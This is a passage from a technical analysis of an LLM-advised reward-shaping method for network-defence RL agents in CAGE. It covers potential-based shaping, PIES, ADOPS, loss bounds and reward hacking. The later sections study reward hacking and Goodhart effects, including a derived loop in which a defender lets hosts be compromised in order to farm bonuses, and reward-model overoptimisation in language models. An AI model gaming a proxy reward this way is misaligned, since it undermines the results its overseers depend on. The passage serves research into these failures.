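| CAGE 2, B-line | 100,000 | −61.3 | −89.7 | −88.1 |
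| CAGE 2, B-line | 300,000 | −17.9 | −21.5 | −24.7 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | 100,000 | −98.8 | −139.9 | −132.7 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | 300,000 | −28.6 | −30.4 | −34.2 |

These scores count environment rewards and exclude the bonus, so an agent could not raise its score just by agreeing with the LLM. The gains therefore reflect better defence in the simulation, but the team does not break the scores down, so it is unclear whether the agent lost fewer servers, suffered fewer Impacts or only made fewer unnecessary restorations.

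Ask the Expert has the best average in every row, but its lead over plain PPO shrinks to between 1.8 and 3.6 points in three of the four settings. In the fourth, CAGE 1 against Meander, the lead grows from 8.9 to 18.0 points. The potential-based bonus is a fairly weak comparison by the end, since it finishes behind plain PPO in the three settings where the lead shrinks.

The agents probably hadn't reached their final scores at 300,000 steps, which is only about 3,000 episodes of 100 steps each. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* describes CAGE 2 agents that trained for 75,000 episodes and stopped improving significantly only after 50,000. Its baseline, a retrained version of the winning competition entry, scored −16.0 against B-line and −17.0 against Meander. Among the 2022 entries that Kiely and colleagues evaluated, one that used ordinary PPO scored about −17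 and −23. The training settings differ, so these comparisons are loose, but they suggest that Ask the Expert helps agents reach ordinary performance sooner but doesn't raise it beyond what PPO can achieve. Faster learning would still be useful, especially in a slow simulator.

It is unclear how much of the final lead is due to chance. Martinez and colleagues trained each method from several random seeds and plot the standard error across them, but they don't state how many seeds they used, and they evaluated each agent on only 20 episodes. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, which used 15 training runs per condition and 1,000 evaluation episodes, reports a standard deviation of 4.3 points for its well-trained baseline against Meander. With that much variation, a 20-episode average would have a standard error of about 1 point, before counting any differences between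 training runs. The 1.8-point lead against Meander in CAGE 2 is therefore too small to rely on, and the two 3.6-point leads are uncertain. Chance is a less likely explanation for the early gaps of 20 to 40 points.

### LLM advice or a rule to restore

The largest early gap in CAGE 1 appears suspiciously soon after the LLM's advice begins. Twenty rollouts of 2,048 steps come to 40,960 steps, so PPO had made only four updates using the LLM's recommendations by the 50,000-step checkpoint, yet the agent was already 36.2 points ahead of plain PPO. Before the advice began, it had received only the weak default bonuses, worth at most 0.001 each. If the team ran two copies of the simulator in parallel, the first query would have come at 81,920 steps, after both early checkpoints against B-line. Perhaps four updates were enough, or perhaps the default bonuses or lucky seeds explain much of the gap,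 but there is no way to tell from the published results.

A second difficulty is that the method rewards Restore whether or not the LLM recommends it. Restore gets half weight as a fallback, and it is the stronger of the two default actions. It gets full weight on any newly compromised host that the LLM's answer leaves out. In the printed algorithm, an answer that the parser rejected completely would leave out every host, so Restore would get a full-weight bonus on every host newly compromised in that rollout. If the parser rejected every answer, Ask the Expert would become a fixed rule that rewards restoring newly compromised hosts.

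A fixed rule of restoring every compromised host might work fairly well. The CAGE reward penalises the defender for a lost host only when the attacker has root access. If the code identifies compromised hosts from those penalties, then every host it identifies already has an intruder with root access. Analyse would only gather information and Remove would fail, so Restore is the only action in the LLM's CAGE 2 vocabulary that could evict the intruder. The fixed rule would therefore capture much of the obvious advice, though an LLM could still add something by recognising that a desktop is not worth restoring or that one server matters more than another.

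Martinez and colleagues report no run with fixed tiers, random tiers or deliberately wrong ones. A run that rewarded only Restore, with no LLM, would probably be the most informative. Zloof and colleagues tested scrambled and reversed lists in alert triage, and most of the improvement remained, which could also be true here. Martinez and colleagues also don't report how often the agent's actions matched the advice, how often the parser rejected an answer, or how many hosts got their tiers from the Restore fallback. Without these figures, nobody can credit the gain to the LLM's advice itself.

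The advantage may also come from extra information. Martinez and colleagues describe the itemised reward as visible to the defender, but the simulator calculates it from the attacker's actual access, so the breakdown could reveal compromises that the alerts miss. Plain PPO receives only the total reward, and the potential-based bonus uses a threat score built from observations. The team also wrote different prompt guidance for B-line and Meander, so some of the expertise came from people who knew how the attacker would behave, which a defender on a working network would rarely know in advance.

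There is some evidence that not every extra reward would have helped. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* tested bonuses of 0.1 and 1.0 for every step on which the CAGE 2 reward would otherwise be 0. Against B-line, the agents learned at about the same rate as the baseline, and their final scores were −15.5 and −15.8, compared with −16.0 without a bonus. Neither difference was statistically significant. Against Meander, neither bonus helped. So it probably matters that Ask the Expert rewards particular actions on particular hosts, though this doesn't show that an LLM has to choose them.

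In a single training run against B-line, Martinez and colleagues measured how evenly the prompts covered the hosts and found more variety than in the raw rollouts. Early in training, for example, the operational server and one enterprise server made up a smaller share of the prompts than of the hard states, as expected with a limit of three cases per host. The team did not compare this way of choosing cases with another, so its benefit to defence remains a guess.

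### Raw or normalised points

The size of the 0.01 bonus depends on its units. If it is in raw CAGE points, it is tiny. A defender that acts at random against B-line loses about 7 points per step, while earning the full bonus on all 100 steps of an episode would add 1 point, the same size as the penalty for one restoration. A bonus this small could produce a 36-point lead within four updates, but that would be surprising.

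Martinez and colleagues mention "synchronized train/evaluation normalization" without explaining what they normalised. They trained their agents with Stable-Baselines3, an open-source library whose normaliser could make the bonus much larger. According to *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize*, the normaliser rescales both observations and rewards by default. It keeps a running total of discounted rewards within each episode, estimates the standard deviation of that total, divides each new reward by it, and clips the result to between −10 and 10. PPO receives only the rescaled reward.

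If the team used this normaliser with its default settings, the method added 0.01 to rewards that the library had already shrunk. With a standard deviation of σ, the bonus would be worth 0.01 × σ raw points:

| Defender's steady loss per step | Approximate σ | Raw value of a full bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 18 | 0.18 |
| 7.3 points (random defender against B-line) | 130 | 1.3 |

These values are rough because they assume the same loss at every step of a 100-step episode. At 1.3 raw points, a full bonus for Restore would exceed the 1-point penalty for using it, even if the restoration achieved nothing. It would also exceed the 0.1-point penalty for losing a desktop for one step, so an agent could gain reward from repeated small break-ins. The bonus would shrink in raw points as the defender improved and σ fell, but early in training it could outweigh the environment reward.

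The published description fits either version. Normalising only the observations would leave the bonus in raw points, and so would a custom normaliser that left rewards alone. Reproducing the results would require knowing which one the team used. Reward scale can matter greatly in CAGE 2 even without an advisor. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* reports that dividing every penalty by ten lowered the agent's final score against Meander from −17.0 to −43.7. Multiplying every penalty by ten sped up early learning against B-line and left the final score about the same.

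### Limits on the influence of bad advice

Martinez and colleagues do not claim that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, as potential-based shaping does. They rely on several limits instead.

The cap of 0.01 prevents one bad recommendation from adding a large reward to a single step. The agent can still earn a bonus each time it follows the same bad recommendation, and how much the cap limits the bonus's influence depends on the scale of the environment's rewards. The bonus is never negative, so an agent that ignores the recommendations keeps its original reward. But PPO learns from advantages, so a bonus for one action lowers the advantages of the alternatives, even though their rewards haven't changed.

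PPO chooses every action, so the LLM can't directly make the agent wipe a healthy server during training. This helps protect the agent from a single absurd answer that expires before the agent has learned much from it. It offers less protection when the LLM makes the same plausible mistake at every query, because the bonus is meant to make the recommended actions more likely.

The parser keeps unreadable or invented actions out of the tiers. It checks only the form of the advice, so a poor recommendation, such as using Remove against an intruder with root access, would pass. If the answer for a host is missing, Restore gets the full-weight bonus on that host, a default that Martinez and colleagues call conservative. This is reasonable if the main danger is leaving an intruder in place, but restoring a host is also disruptive, and Restore is the only defensive action that the CAGE reward penalises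 directly.

Expiry stops advice given early in training from earning rewards indefinitely, which is useful because a half-trained agent loses different hosts from a competent one. But expiry doesn't reverse the policy updates that the old advice already influenced, and the defaults that replace that advice still favour Restore and Remove. It also doesn't help if the next query produces the same bad recommendation.

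Discarding the LLM after training keeps it off the live network, but the policy retains what it learned from the advice. If the agent learned from the bonus to restore desktops unnecessarily, it would keep doing so after deployment.

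## When a bonus changes which policy is best

A shaping bonus changes the best policy when it outweighs a real difference between two courses of action. Suppose an intruder has an ordinary user account on a server. Restoring the server costs the defender 1 point. Removing the intruder's process is free but sometimes fails, and the failures cost 0.5 points on average, so Remove is better by 0.5. Now suppose the advisor recommends Restore, which gets a weight of 1.0, while Remove gets 0.3. The designer multiplies both weights by a scale β and adds the result to the reward:

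Restore: −1 + β

Remove: −0.5 + 0.3β

Restore scores higher once 0.7β exceeds 0.5, or when β is above about 0.71. Martinez and colleagues use the same two weights with β = 0.01. If their bonus is in raw CAGE points, it favours Restore by only 0.007 points here, and it can reverse only choices that were separated by less than that before the bonus.

The agent never gives up more task reward in a single decision than it gains in bonus, because otherwise switching would lower its total reward. This makes it possible to put a bound on the task reward it loses over an episode.

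### A bound on the lost return

The following derivation covers any bonus between 0 and b per step, however bad the advice. Let J be a policy's expected discounted return from the environment and B its expected discounted return from the bonus. Let π\* be the policy with the highest J, and π′ the policy with the highest total, J + B. By definition,

J(π′) + B(π′) ≥ J(π\*) + B(π\*)

and therefore

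J(π\*) − J(π′) ≤ B(π′) − B(π\*)

The left side is the true return that the agent loses by following π′. The right side is largest when π′ earns the full bonus on every step and π\* never earns any, so over T steps the loss is at most

b × (1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = b × (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

With a discount of 0.99 and 100 steps, the discount factors add up to about 63.4. The policy that is best with a bonus of 0.01 can therefore score at most about 0.63 points below the policy that is best without it, which is less than the penalty for one early restoration. With b = 2.5, the size that Tholl and colleagues used in another network-defence experiment, this limit rises to about 158 points, which is too loose to guarantee much on the CAGE 2 scale. A defender that only uses Restore scores −184 against B-line, or roughly −117 after discounting if it loses points at an even rate, so the limit would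 not rule out an even worse defender.

Both figures are worst cases. If good defence usually matches the advice, π\* also earns most of the bonus, and the possible loss is much smaller. But if Stable-Baselines3 rescaled the rewards in Ask the Expert so that a full bonus was worth 1.3 raw points early in training, the bound at that stage would be about 82 instead of 0.63. The loss in CAGE score can also be larger than the bound, because the score is undiscounted while the bound applies to the discounted sum, where a point lost on the last step of an episode counts for only 0.37.

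The bound applies to the best policy under the altered reward, which training may never reach. If training stops at a policy whose total return is ε below the best possible, the true loss can be as large as the bound plus ε. The agents in Ask the Expert were probably still improving when training ended, so ε may well have been several points. A bonus that moves the optimum by up to 0.63 points is then reasonable if it brings the agent much closer to that optimum.

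### Earning the bonus through repeated break-ins

Ask the Expert gives a bonus only on steps when the attacker compromises a new host. But the defender affects how often that happens, because a host that it cleans and then loses again counts as new. Assuming a full bonus on every step may therefore be less pessimistic than it looks.

This creates a possible loop, again derived from the reward rules rather than observed by Martinez and colleagues. The defender lets the attacker take a desktop, earns a bonus of b, evicts the attacker and waits for the next break-in. Let c be the environment reward the defender loses in one such cycle, compared with keeping the attacker out. If we ignore discounting within the cycle, each repetition changes the defender's total reward by b − c. If b is larger than c, a defender that allows repeated break-ins earns more than one that allows none.

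In CAGE 2, c is 1.1 for one step of root access on a desktop and one restoration. A raw bonus of 0.01 is far too small to make the loop worthwhile, but a bonus of 1.3 would be enough. With a cycle of four steps, the defender could fit 25 cycles into an episode, collecting 32.5 points in bonuses and losing 27.5 in penalties. Its total would be +5, compared with 0 for a defender that kept the attacker out throughout, even though it would score 27.5 points worse before bonuses.

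Better advice would not remove this incentive. Even if every recommendation were the ideal response to a break-in, a defender that prevented break-ins could not earn the bonus.

In a well-known precedent, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They gave it extra reward for progress towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. According to Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, the agent ended up riding in a loop, which earned the extra reward on every lap because part of each lap led towards the goal and the rest carried no penalty.

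### Why potential-based shaping is safe

The bicycle agent would have gained nothing from circling if riding away had cost as much as riding closer earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in the score. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the bonus is

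F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses for the first three steps of an episode:

Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

Step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

Step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The same argument works from any later state s, where the bonus lowers the value of every available action by Φ(s) and so doesn't change how the actions rank.

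For the break-in loop, suppose the potential is 0 while a desktop is clean and −1 while an intruder has it:

| Event | Bonus | Discounted to the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder takes the desktop | −0.99 | −0.9900 |
| Intruder stays for another step | +0.01 | +0.0099 |
| Defender restores the desktop | +1.00 | +0.9801 |
| Total | | 0 |

The small reward for letting the intruder stay makes the total bonus around the loop zero, though it looks perverse on its own. The defender therefore gains nothing from the bonus by going round the loop, however long the intruder stays.

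CAGE episodes stop after 100 steps, possibly with several machines compromised. Behboudian and colleagues point out that the term left over from the final state has to be removed, for example by setting the last potential to zero. Martinez and colleagues do not mention doing this for their own potential-based comparison. If the term remains, the agent has an extra incentive to finish the episode with a low threat score, which is a fairly mild distortion in this setting. The potential Martinez and colleagues use also depends on observations instead of the hidden state, but this is less of a problem because the intermediate terms cancel either way.

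Ng and colleagues also proved, as a partial converse, that any other kind of added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Porteus with an earlier version of the safe transformation in 1975 and points out that the converse depends on an assumption about how states can follow one another. The converse does not settle whether a particular bonus does harm in a particular environment. In the server example, a bonus of 0.01 for Restore is not potential-based, yet Remove remains the better action.

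Leaving the best policy unchanged does not guarantee faster learning either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) studied agents that learn a value for each action in each state. He proved that an agent given a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but has the potential added to its initial value estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at those values, and an agent needs time to correct a poor guess. PPO works differently, but this may help explain why the potential-based agents in Martinez and colleagues' experiments finished behind plain PPO in three of the four settings.

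### Fitting advice about actions into a potential

A potential over states can't express a preference for Restore over Remove directly, because it scores situations and not choices. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended it to pairs of a state and an action, so that the bonus becomes

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. The designer can now give recommended actions a higher potential. The bonuses still telescope, but the remainder is −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action. To choose correctly, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions. With the numbers from the server example and β = 1:

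| Action | True value | Potential | Value learned with the bonus | After adding the potential back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Restore | −1.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The advice affects the agent mainly at the start of training. If both estimates start at 0, adding the potentials gives 1.0 for Restore and 0.3 for Remove, so the agent tries Restore first. As the estimates approach the values in the table, the agent switches to Remove. PPO doesn't choose actions by comparing estimated values, so it has no obvious place for this correction.

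The designer still has to find a suitable potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed to learn one automatically from any bonus R_E(s, a), such as 1 for a recommended action and 0 otherwise. While the agent trains, a second learner adjusts the potential until, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −R_E(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R_E(s, a), so once the potential settles, the shaping reward equals the expert's bonus. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed the agent needed no correction if the potential started at zero.

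The rearranged equation suggests that this is wrong. An agent that receives the expert's whole bonus without correction is effectively receiving an ordinary bonus, which can change the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error. The shaping rewards from time t onwards add up to minus the potential at time t, but the original proof used the potential at time 0, which is the correct adjustment only for the first action.

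They demonstrated the failure on a grid of four squares. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and a deliberately bad expert gave 1 point for each move away from it. The discount factor was 0.3. An agent next to the goal could therefore get 1 point by entering it, or 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, about 1.10, by repeatedly stepping away and back. Across 50 runs, agents trained with the 2015 method did not settle on the best route, even with more exploration. Agents that added the current potential back found it.

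However, when the team replaced the bad expert with a good one, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential keeps falling during training as the second learner receives more positive advice. The agent therefore adds back a lower potential than the one used to shape its earlier rewards, and the difference biases it against the recommended actions.

### Letting the advice fade

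Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the environment reward alone. The agent learns one set of action values from the environment and another from the advice. It chooses the action with the highest value of

environment value + ξ × advice value

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode until it reaches 0. After that, the agent acts only on what it has learned from the environment, so even very bad advice can't change which policy is best. The guarantee assumes that the agent then keeps learning and exploring for long enough to correct any bad behavior it has learned.

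On the four-square grid, PIES found the best route with both experts, although good advice barely sped up learning in such an easy task. The benefit was clearer on a 20 × 20 grid and in a simulation of balancing a pole on a moving cart. One weakness is that the team tuned C to the quality of the advice, using 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one, so bad advice disappeared ten times sooner. Someone who relies on an LLM to defend a network usually doesn't know in advance whether its advice is good.

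Fading can also remove a bonus that the agent still needs. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted PIES to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. They reduced this bonus to zero by halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped rapidly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. In theory, removing the bonus made the best policy in training the same as the best policy for the game, but the agent could no longer learn it.

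CAGE gives a reward at every step, so a defender there should depend less on its bonus. Martinez and colleagues do not fade their bonus. Fading would make little sense in Zloof and colleagues' alert-triage method, because it has no reward for correct verdicts to replace the reward based on the list.

Another way to cancel a bonus is to give it during the episode and subtract it at the end. Forbes and colleagues tested an earlier method that does this, called potential-based intrinsic motivation. If the agent's bonuses have a discounted total of U, the final step of an episode with N steps carries a penalty of U / γ^(N−1), so every policy ends up with a total discounted bonus of zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes can be very long, the penalty grew so large that the agents never scored a point, although the team ran each version only once. Small bonuses would cause much less trouble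 in CAGE. With bonuses of at most 0.01, a discount of 0.99 and 100 steps, the final penalty would be no more than about 1.7 points. With bonuses of up to 2.5, it could reach about 426, which would probably swamp everything else the agent learned from that step.

### Adjusting the bonus for each action

Potential-based methods make the total bonus independent of the agent's choices. This is stricter than necessary, since a bonus can favour one action and still leave the best action in first place. Forbes and colleagues use this freedom in a method called action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS). It keeps separate estimates of the return from the environment and the return from the bonus. It then checks each action against the current policy's average in the same state:

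- If the action is worse than average for the environment reward, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action's total below average.
- If the action is at least average for the environment reward, ADOPS raises the bonus if necessary, so that the total does not fall below average.

In the server example with β = 1, suppose the agent currently chooses Remove and Restore equally often and the episode ends after this decision. The average environment value is −0.75 and the average bonus is 0.65, so the average total is −0.10:

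| Action | Environment value | Original bonus | Original total | Adjusted bonus | Adjusted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.10 |
| Restore | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | just under 0.9 | just under −0.10 |

Restore scores 0.2 higher than Remove under the original bonus, but Remove scores very slightly higher after the adjustment. ADOPS keeps most of the expert's bonus and changes only the part that would reverse the order of the two policies.

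The proof assumes that the estimates of both returns are accurate and that training never settles on a policy that changing one action in one state would clearly improve. Forbes and colleagues consider the second assumption a modest requirement for any competent learning algorithm. Accurate estimates seem harder to get, especially early in training, when advice would help the agent most. ADOPS can correctly give Restore a smaller bonus only if its estimates already rank Remove as better for the network, and an agent with reliable estimates of this would have little need for the expert.

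To reduce the problem, the team also tested a version that phases in the adjustment while keeping the original bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, over 20 runs per method, this version scored higher than an agent with the unadjusted exploration bonus (p = 0.038), and every version of ADOPS outperformed PIES. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one game with a curiosity bonus. Forbes and colleagues did not test the method with an expert's advice, including advice that was systematically wrong.

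### Rewarding an expert's log-probability

There is one case in which a reward for agreement is itself potential-based shaping. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study agents that learn by imitating an expert. They assume that the expert is *soft-optimal*, meaning that it maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Such an expert prefers better actions but gives every action some chance. In state s, it chooses action a with probability

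π_E(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here Q is the value of the action and V is the value of the state, both including the bonus for variety. Q is also equal to the immediate reward r plus the expected value of the next state. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log π_E(a | s) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

The last two terms are a potential-based bonus with V as the potential. Xu and colleagues use episodes of fixed length and no discounting, so γ is 1 and V is zero after the last step. Using the logarithm of the expert's probability for the chosen action as the only reward therefore ranks all policies exactly as the true reward would.

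In the server example, a soft-optimal expert would choose Remove about 62% of the time and Restore, the worse action, about 38%. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.47 and −0.97, which differ by 0.5, exactly the true difference in value. An agent that maximises this reward learns to always choose Remove, so it can outperform the expert.

The result extends to a reward for agreement on top of the environment reward. If the designer multiplies the logarithm by c and adds it to r, the agent receives

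(1 + c) × r + c × (E[V(s′)] − V(s))

Multiplying every environment reward by the same positive number does not change the best policy, and neither does adding the potential-based remainder. With this kind of expert, the designer can therefore make the reward for agreement as large as they like without changing the best policy.

The conditions are demanding, though, because the expert must be soft-optimal for the true reward in every state and the agent must receive the exact logarithm on every step. Xu and colleagues estimate the probabilities from recorded demonstrations, and they expect the estimates to be accurate mainly in situations similar to those the expert visited. A half-trained defender will often face different ones. The researchers also use the estimated reward only as a starting point and revise it during further training. Their proof covers problems small enough to list every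 state and action. Their experiments used eight simulated control tasks with three random seeds. The experts were agents trained on the true reward, so the results provide little evidence about mistaken advisors.

A ranked list doesn't meet these conditions. It gives an order but no probabilities, and its fixed rank weights can't reflect how much better one action is than another in a particular state. Remove might be better than Restore by 0.5 points in one state and by 0.01 in another, but the gap between the first two weights stays the same.

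The bonus doesn't change which policy is best if the list's top entry is always the best action and the agent can earn the same full bonus for choosing it on every step. The best policy then earns both the highest environment return and the highest possible bonus, so no other policy can have a higher total. This argument fails if the top entry is sometimes wrong. It also fails if the bonus depends on new break-ins, because good defence leaves fewer chances to earn it.

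The logarithm also makes it possible to calculate how a mistaken expert changes the best policy. If the expert is soft-optimal for some other reward r̂, the same algebra shows that the agent's best policy maximises r + c × r̂, a mixture of the true goal and the expert's. Suppose the expert ignores the penalty for restoring a server. It values Restore at 0 and Remove at −0.5, so its log-probability is 0.5 higher for Restore, while the true reward is 0.5 higher for Remove. The best policy chooses Remove when c is below 1 and Restore when c is above 1.

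## How agreement with the expert can part from good defence

An advisor can be right most of the time and still be a poor target for training. Suppose a defender is in a common state 90% of the time and in a rare state the other 10%. In common states the list is right, and following it gains 1 point over acting at random. In rare states the list is wrong, and following it loses 5 points compared with acting at random. An agent that always follows the list gains, on average,

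0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

An agent that follows the list in common states and acts at random in rare ones gains 0.9. It defends better than an agent that always follows the list, even though it agrees with the advisor less. The list is still useful, because always following it gains 0.4 over acting at random. If the loss in rare states were more than 9 points, always following the list would be worse than acting at random.

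### Agreement and results during training

Let p be the share of common states in which the agent follows the list, and q the share of rare states in which it does so. Otherwise it acts at random. Ignoring random choices that happen to match the list,

agreement = 0.9p + 0.1q

average gain = 0.9p − 0.5q

Common states make up nine-tenths of the training data, so the agent will probably learn to follow the list there first. With invented values for p and q, training might go like this:

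| Stage | p | q | Agreement | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Early | 60% | 10% | 55% | 0.49 |
| Middle | 95% | 25% | 88% | 0.73 |
| Late | 100% | 60% | 96% | 0.60 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |

Agreement and results rise together until the agent has little left to learn in common states. After that, the agent can raise agreement further only by following the expert's bad advice in rare states, which someone tracking agreement alone would mistake for steady progress.

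The decline depends on the order of learning. If p and q rose at the same pace, the average gain would climb steadily to 0.4. The agent would still miss more than half of the available gain, but no drop in its results would reveal the problem.

The example also assumes that the agent earns reward only for agreement, which is nearly true of I2C-GRPO. In Ask the Expert, the environment reward would also include the 5-point loss. The bound on lost return then limits the damage, if the 0.01 bonus is in raw points.

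### When a proxy reward is hackable

The example is a case of *reward hacking*, in which optimising a proxy reward leads to poor results on the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, one has the higher proxy return and the other has the higher true return. Otherwise, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

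They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms earns more than another under the proxy while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the attic is worth 1 to the owner and the other two are worth 2. As a rough guide, a proxy can safely leave things out if they are worth less in total than any single thing that remains.

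A proxy reward that ignores differences in importance can also go wrong. Suppose the owner values a clean attic at 1 point, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2, while the proxy gives 1 point for each. This proxy is unhackable, meaning that raising the proxy reward never makes the result worse for the owner. But if the kitchen is worth 3 points to the owner, cleaning the attic and bedroom still earns more from the proxy than cleaning the kitchen (2 points against 1), though it is worth less to the owner (2.5 against 3). Giving equal weight to every rank on an expert's list carries the same risk.

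The safe cases exist because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. They are much more limited for the policies that PPO and GRPO train, which choose actions with some probability. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. An expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. When two such sums use different weights, the agent can usually raise one while lowering the other.

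Even a list with no errors is hackable by this definition. Suppose following it gains 1 point in common states and 5 in rare ones. An agent that follows it half the time everywhere has 50% agreement and an average gain of 0.70. If the agent instead follows it 55% of the time in common states and 20% in rare ones, agreement rises to 51.5% but the gain falls to about 0.60. Yet always following the list is the best policy under both measures. Hackability therefore shows that training could do harm before the agent reaches that policy, but does not show that it will. Skalse and colleagues describe their definitions as conservative.

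*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and argues that reward hacking needs a threshold of true reward below which the result counts as a failure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a version it credits to Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy but the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

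This seems the more useful definition for a defender, but whether a policy counts as hacking depends heavily on the reference policy. In the 90/10 example, always following the list beats a random defender, so it isn't hacking relative to that reference, but it is hacking relative to a defender that already gains 0.6. For Ask the Expert, a natural reference is plain PPO, and Martinez and colleagues' agents beat it in all four settings. Their results therefore show no sign of hacking in this sense, although their agents may not have reached the policy that maximises the combined reward.

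### More optimisation, worse results

How hard the agent optimises the proxy matters as well as how good the proxy is. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) quantified how hard an agent optimises. In one of their two methods, the agent maximises the proxy reward plus α times a bonus for varied choices. With a large α it acts almost at random, and as α shrinks it optimises the proxy more completely. They define optimisation pressure as e^(−α), which rises towards 1 as α falls towards 0.

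The researchers tested small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. For each one, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to get proxies of varying quality. In 19.3% of the experiments, optimising the proxy fully gave a lower true return than optimising it less. The researchers computed each policy with an exact planning method, so noisy training data did not cause the drop.

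Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible points fill a solid with flat faces. Optimisation moves the point in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, both returns almost always rise at first. Eventually the point reaches a face and has to move along it, which may lower the true return. Something similar happens in the 90/10 example when p reaches 100%.

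The 19.3% figure shows that a decline is fairly common even without a deliberate flaw in the proxy. It does not estimate the risk for an expert's list, because the errors in such a list are hardly random. People who look for faulty proxies find reward hacking more often. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for several environments and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings.

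Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the decline. In the 90/10 example, however, the agent has already learned some of the bad advice by the middle stage, so stopping there gives an average gain of 0.73, which is far better than 0.40 but short of 0.90.

The best-known curves of this kind come from language models. In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained a "proxy" reward model on judgements from a "gold" reward model, which they treated as the truth, and then optimised a language model against the proxy. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the gold score rose and then fell, and it fell less when the proxy model was larger or had more training data.

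Later evidence suggests that accuracy is a poor guide to a proxy's safety, contrary to what that result implies. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models against 13 reward models. They measured how often each reward model ranked the best of several responses first, and how much the language model improved according to a separate reward model treated as the ground truth. The correlation between the two stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Choosing an LLM advisor for its average ranking accuracy may therefore not produce the best defender.

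### Wrong advice and missing actions

In the 90/10 example, the advisor is wrong in rare, high-stakes states. Its average score can easily hide these errors because common states dominate the average. *Correlated Proxies* notes that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy differs from the true reward by an arbitrarily large amount in certain states.

Collecting more rankings may not help. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study how to infer a reward from the behaviour of several imperfect experts. They point out that a common statistical approach tends to give higher rewards to whatever the experts do often, even when another action would be better. They also construct cases in which the error of a method based on ranking the experts' behaviour stays above a fixed size, while their own method can recover almost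 the right reward from the same data. Their method needs an upper limit on how far each expert falls short of the best behaviour, and nobody has established such a limit for an LLM that advises network defenders.

This kind of failure has been argued for but not demonstrated in network defence. The bad expert in Behboudian and colleagues' four-square grid taught agents the wrong route, but that expert was wrong everywhere, so the experiment gives little evidence about an expert that is wrong in only a few situations where mistakes do serious harm.

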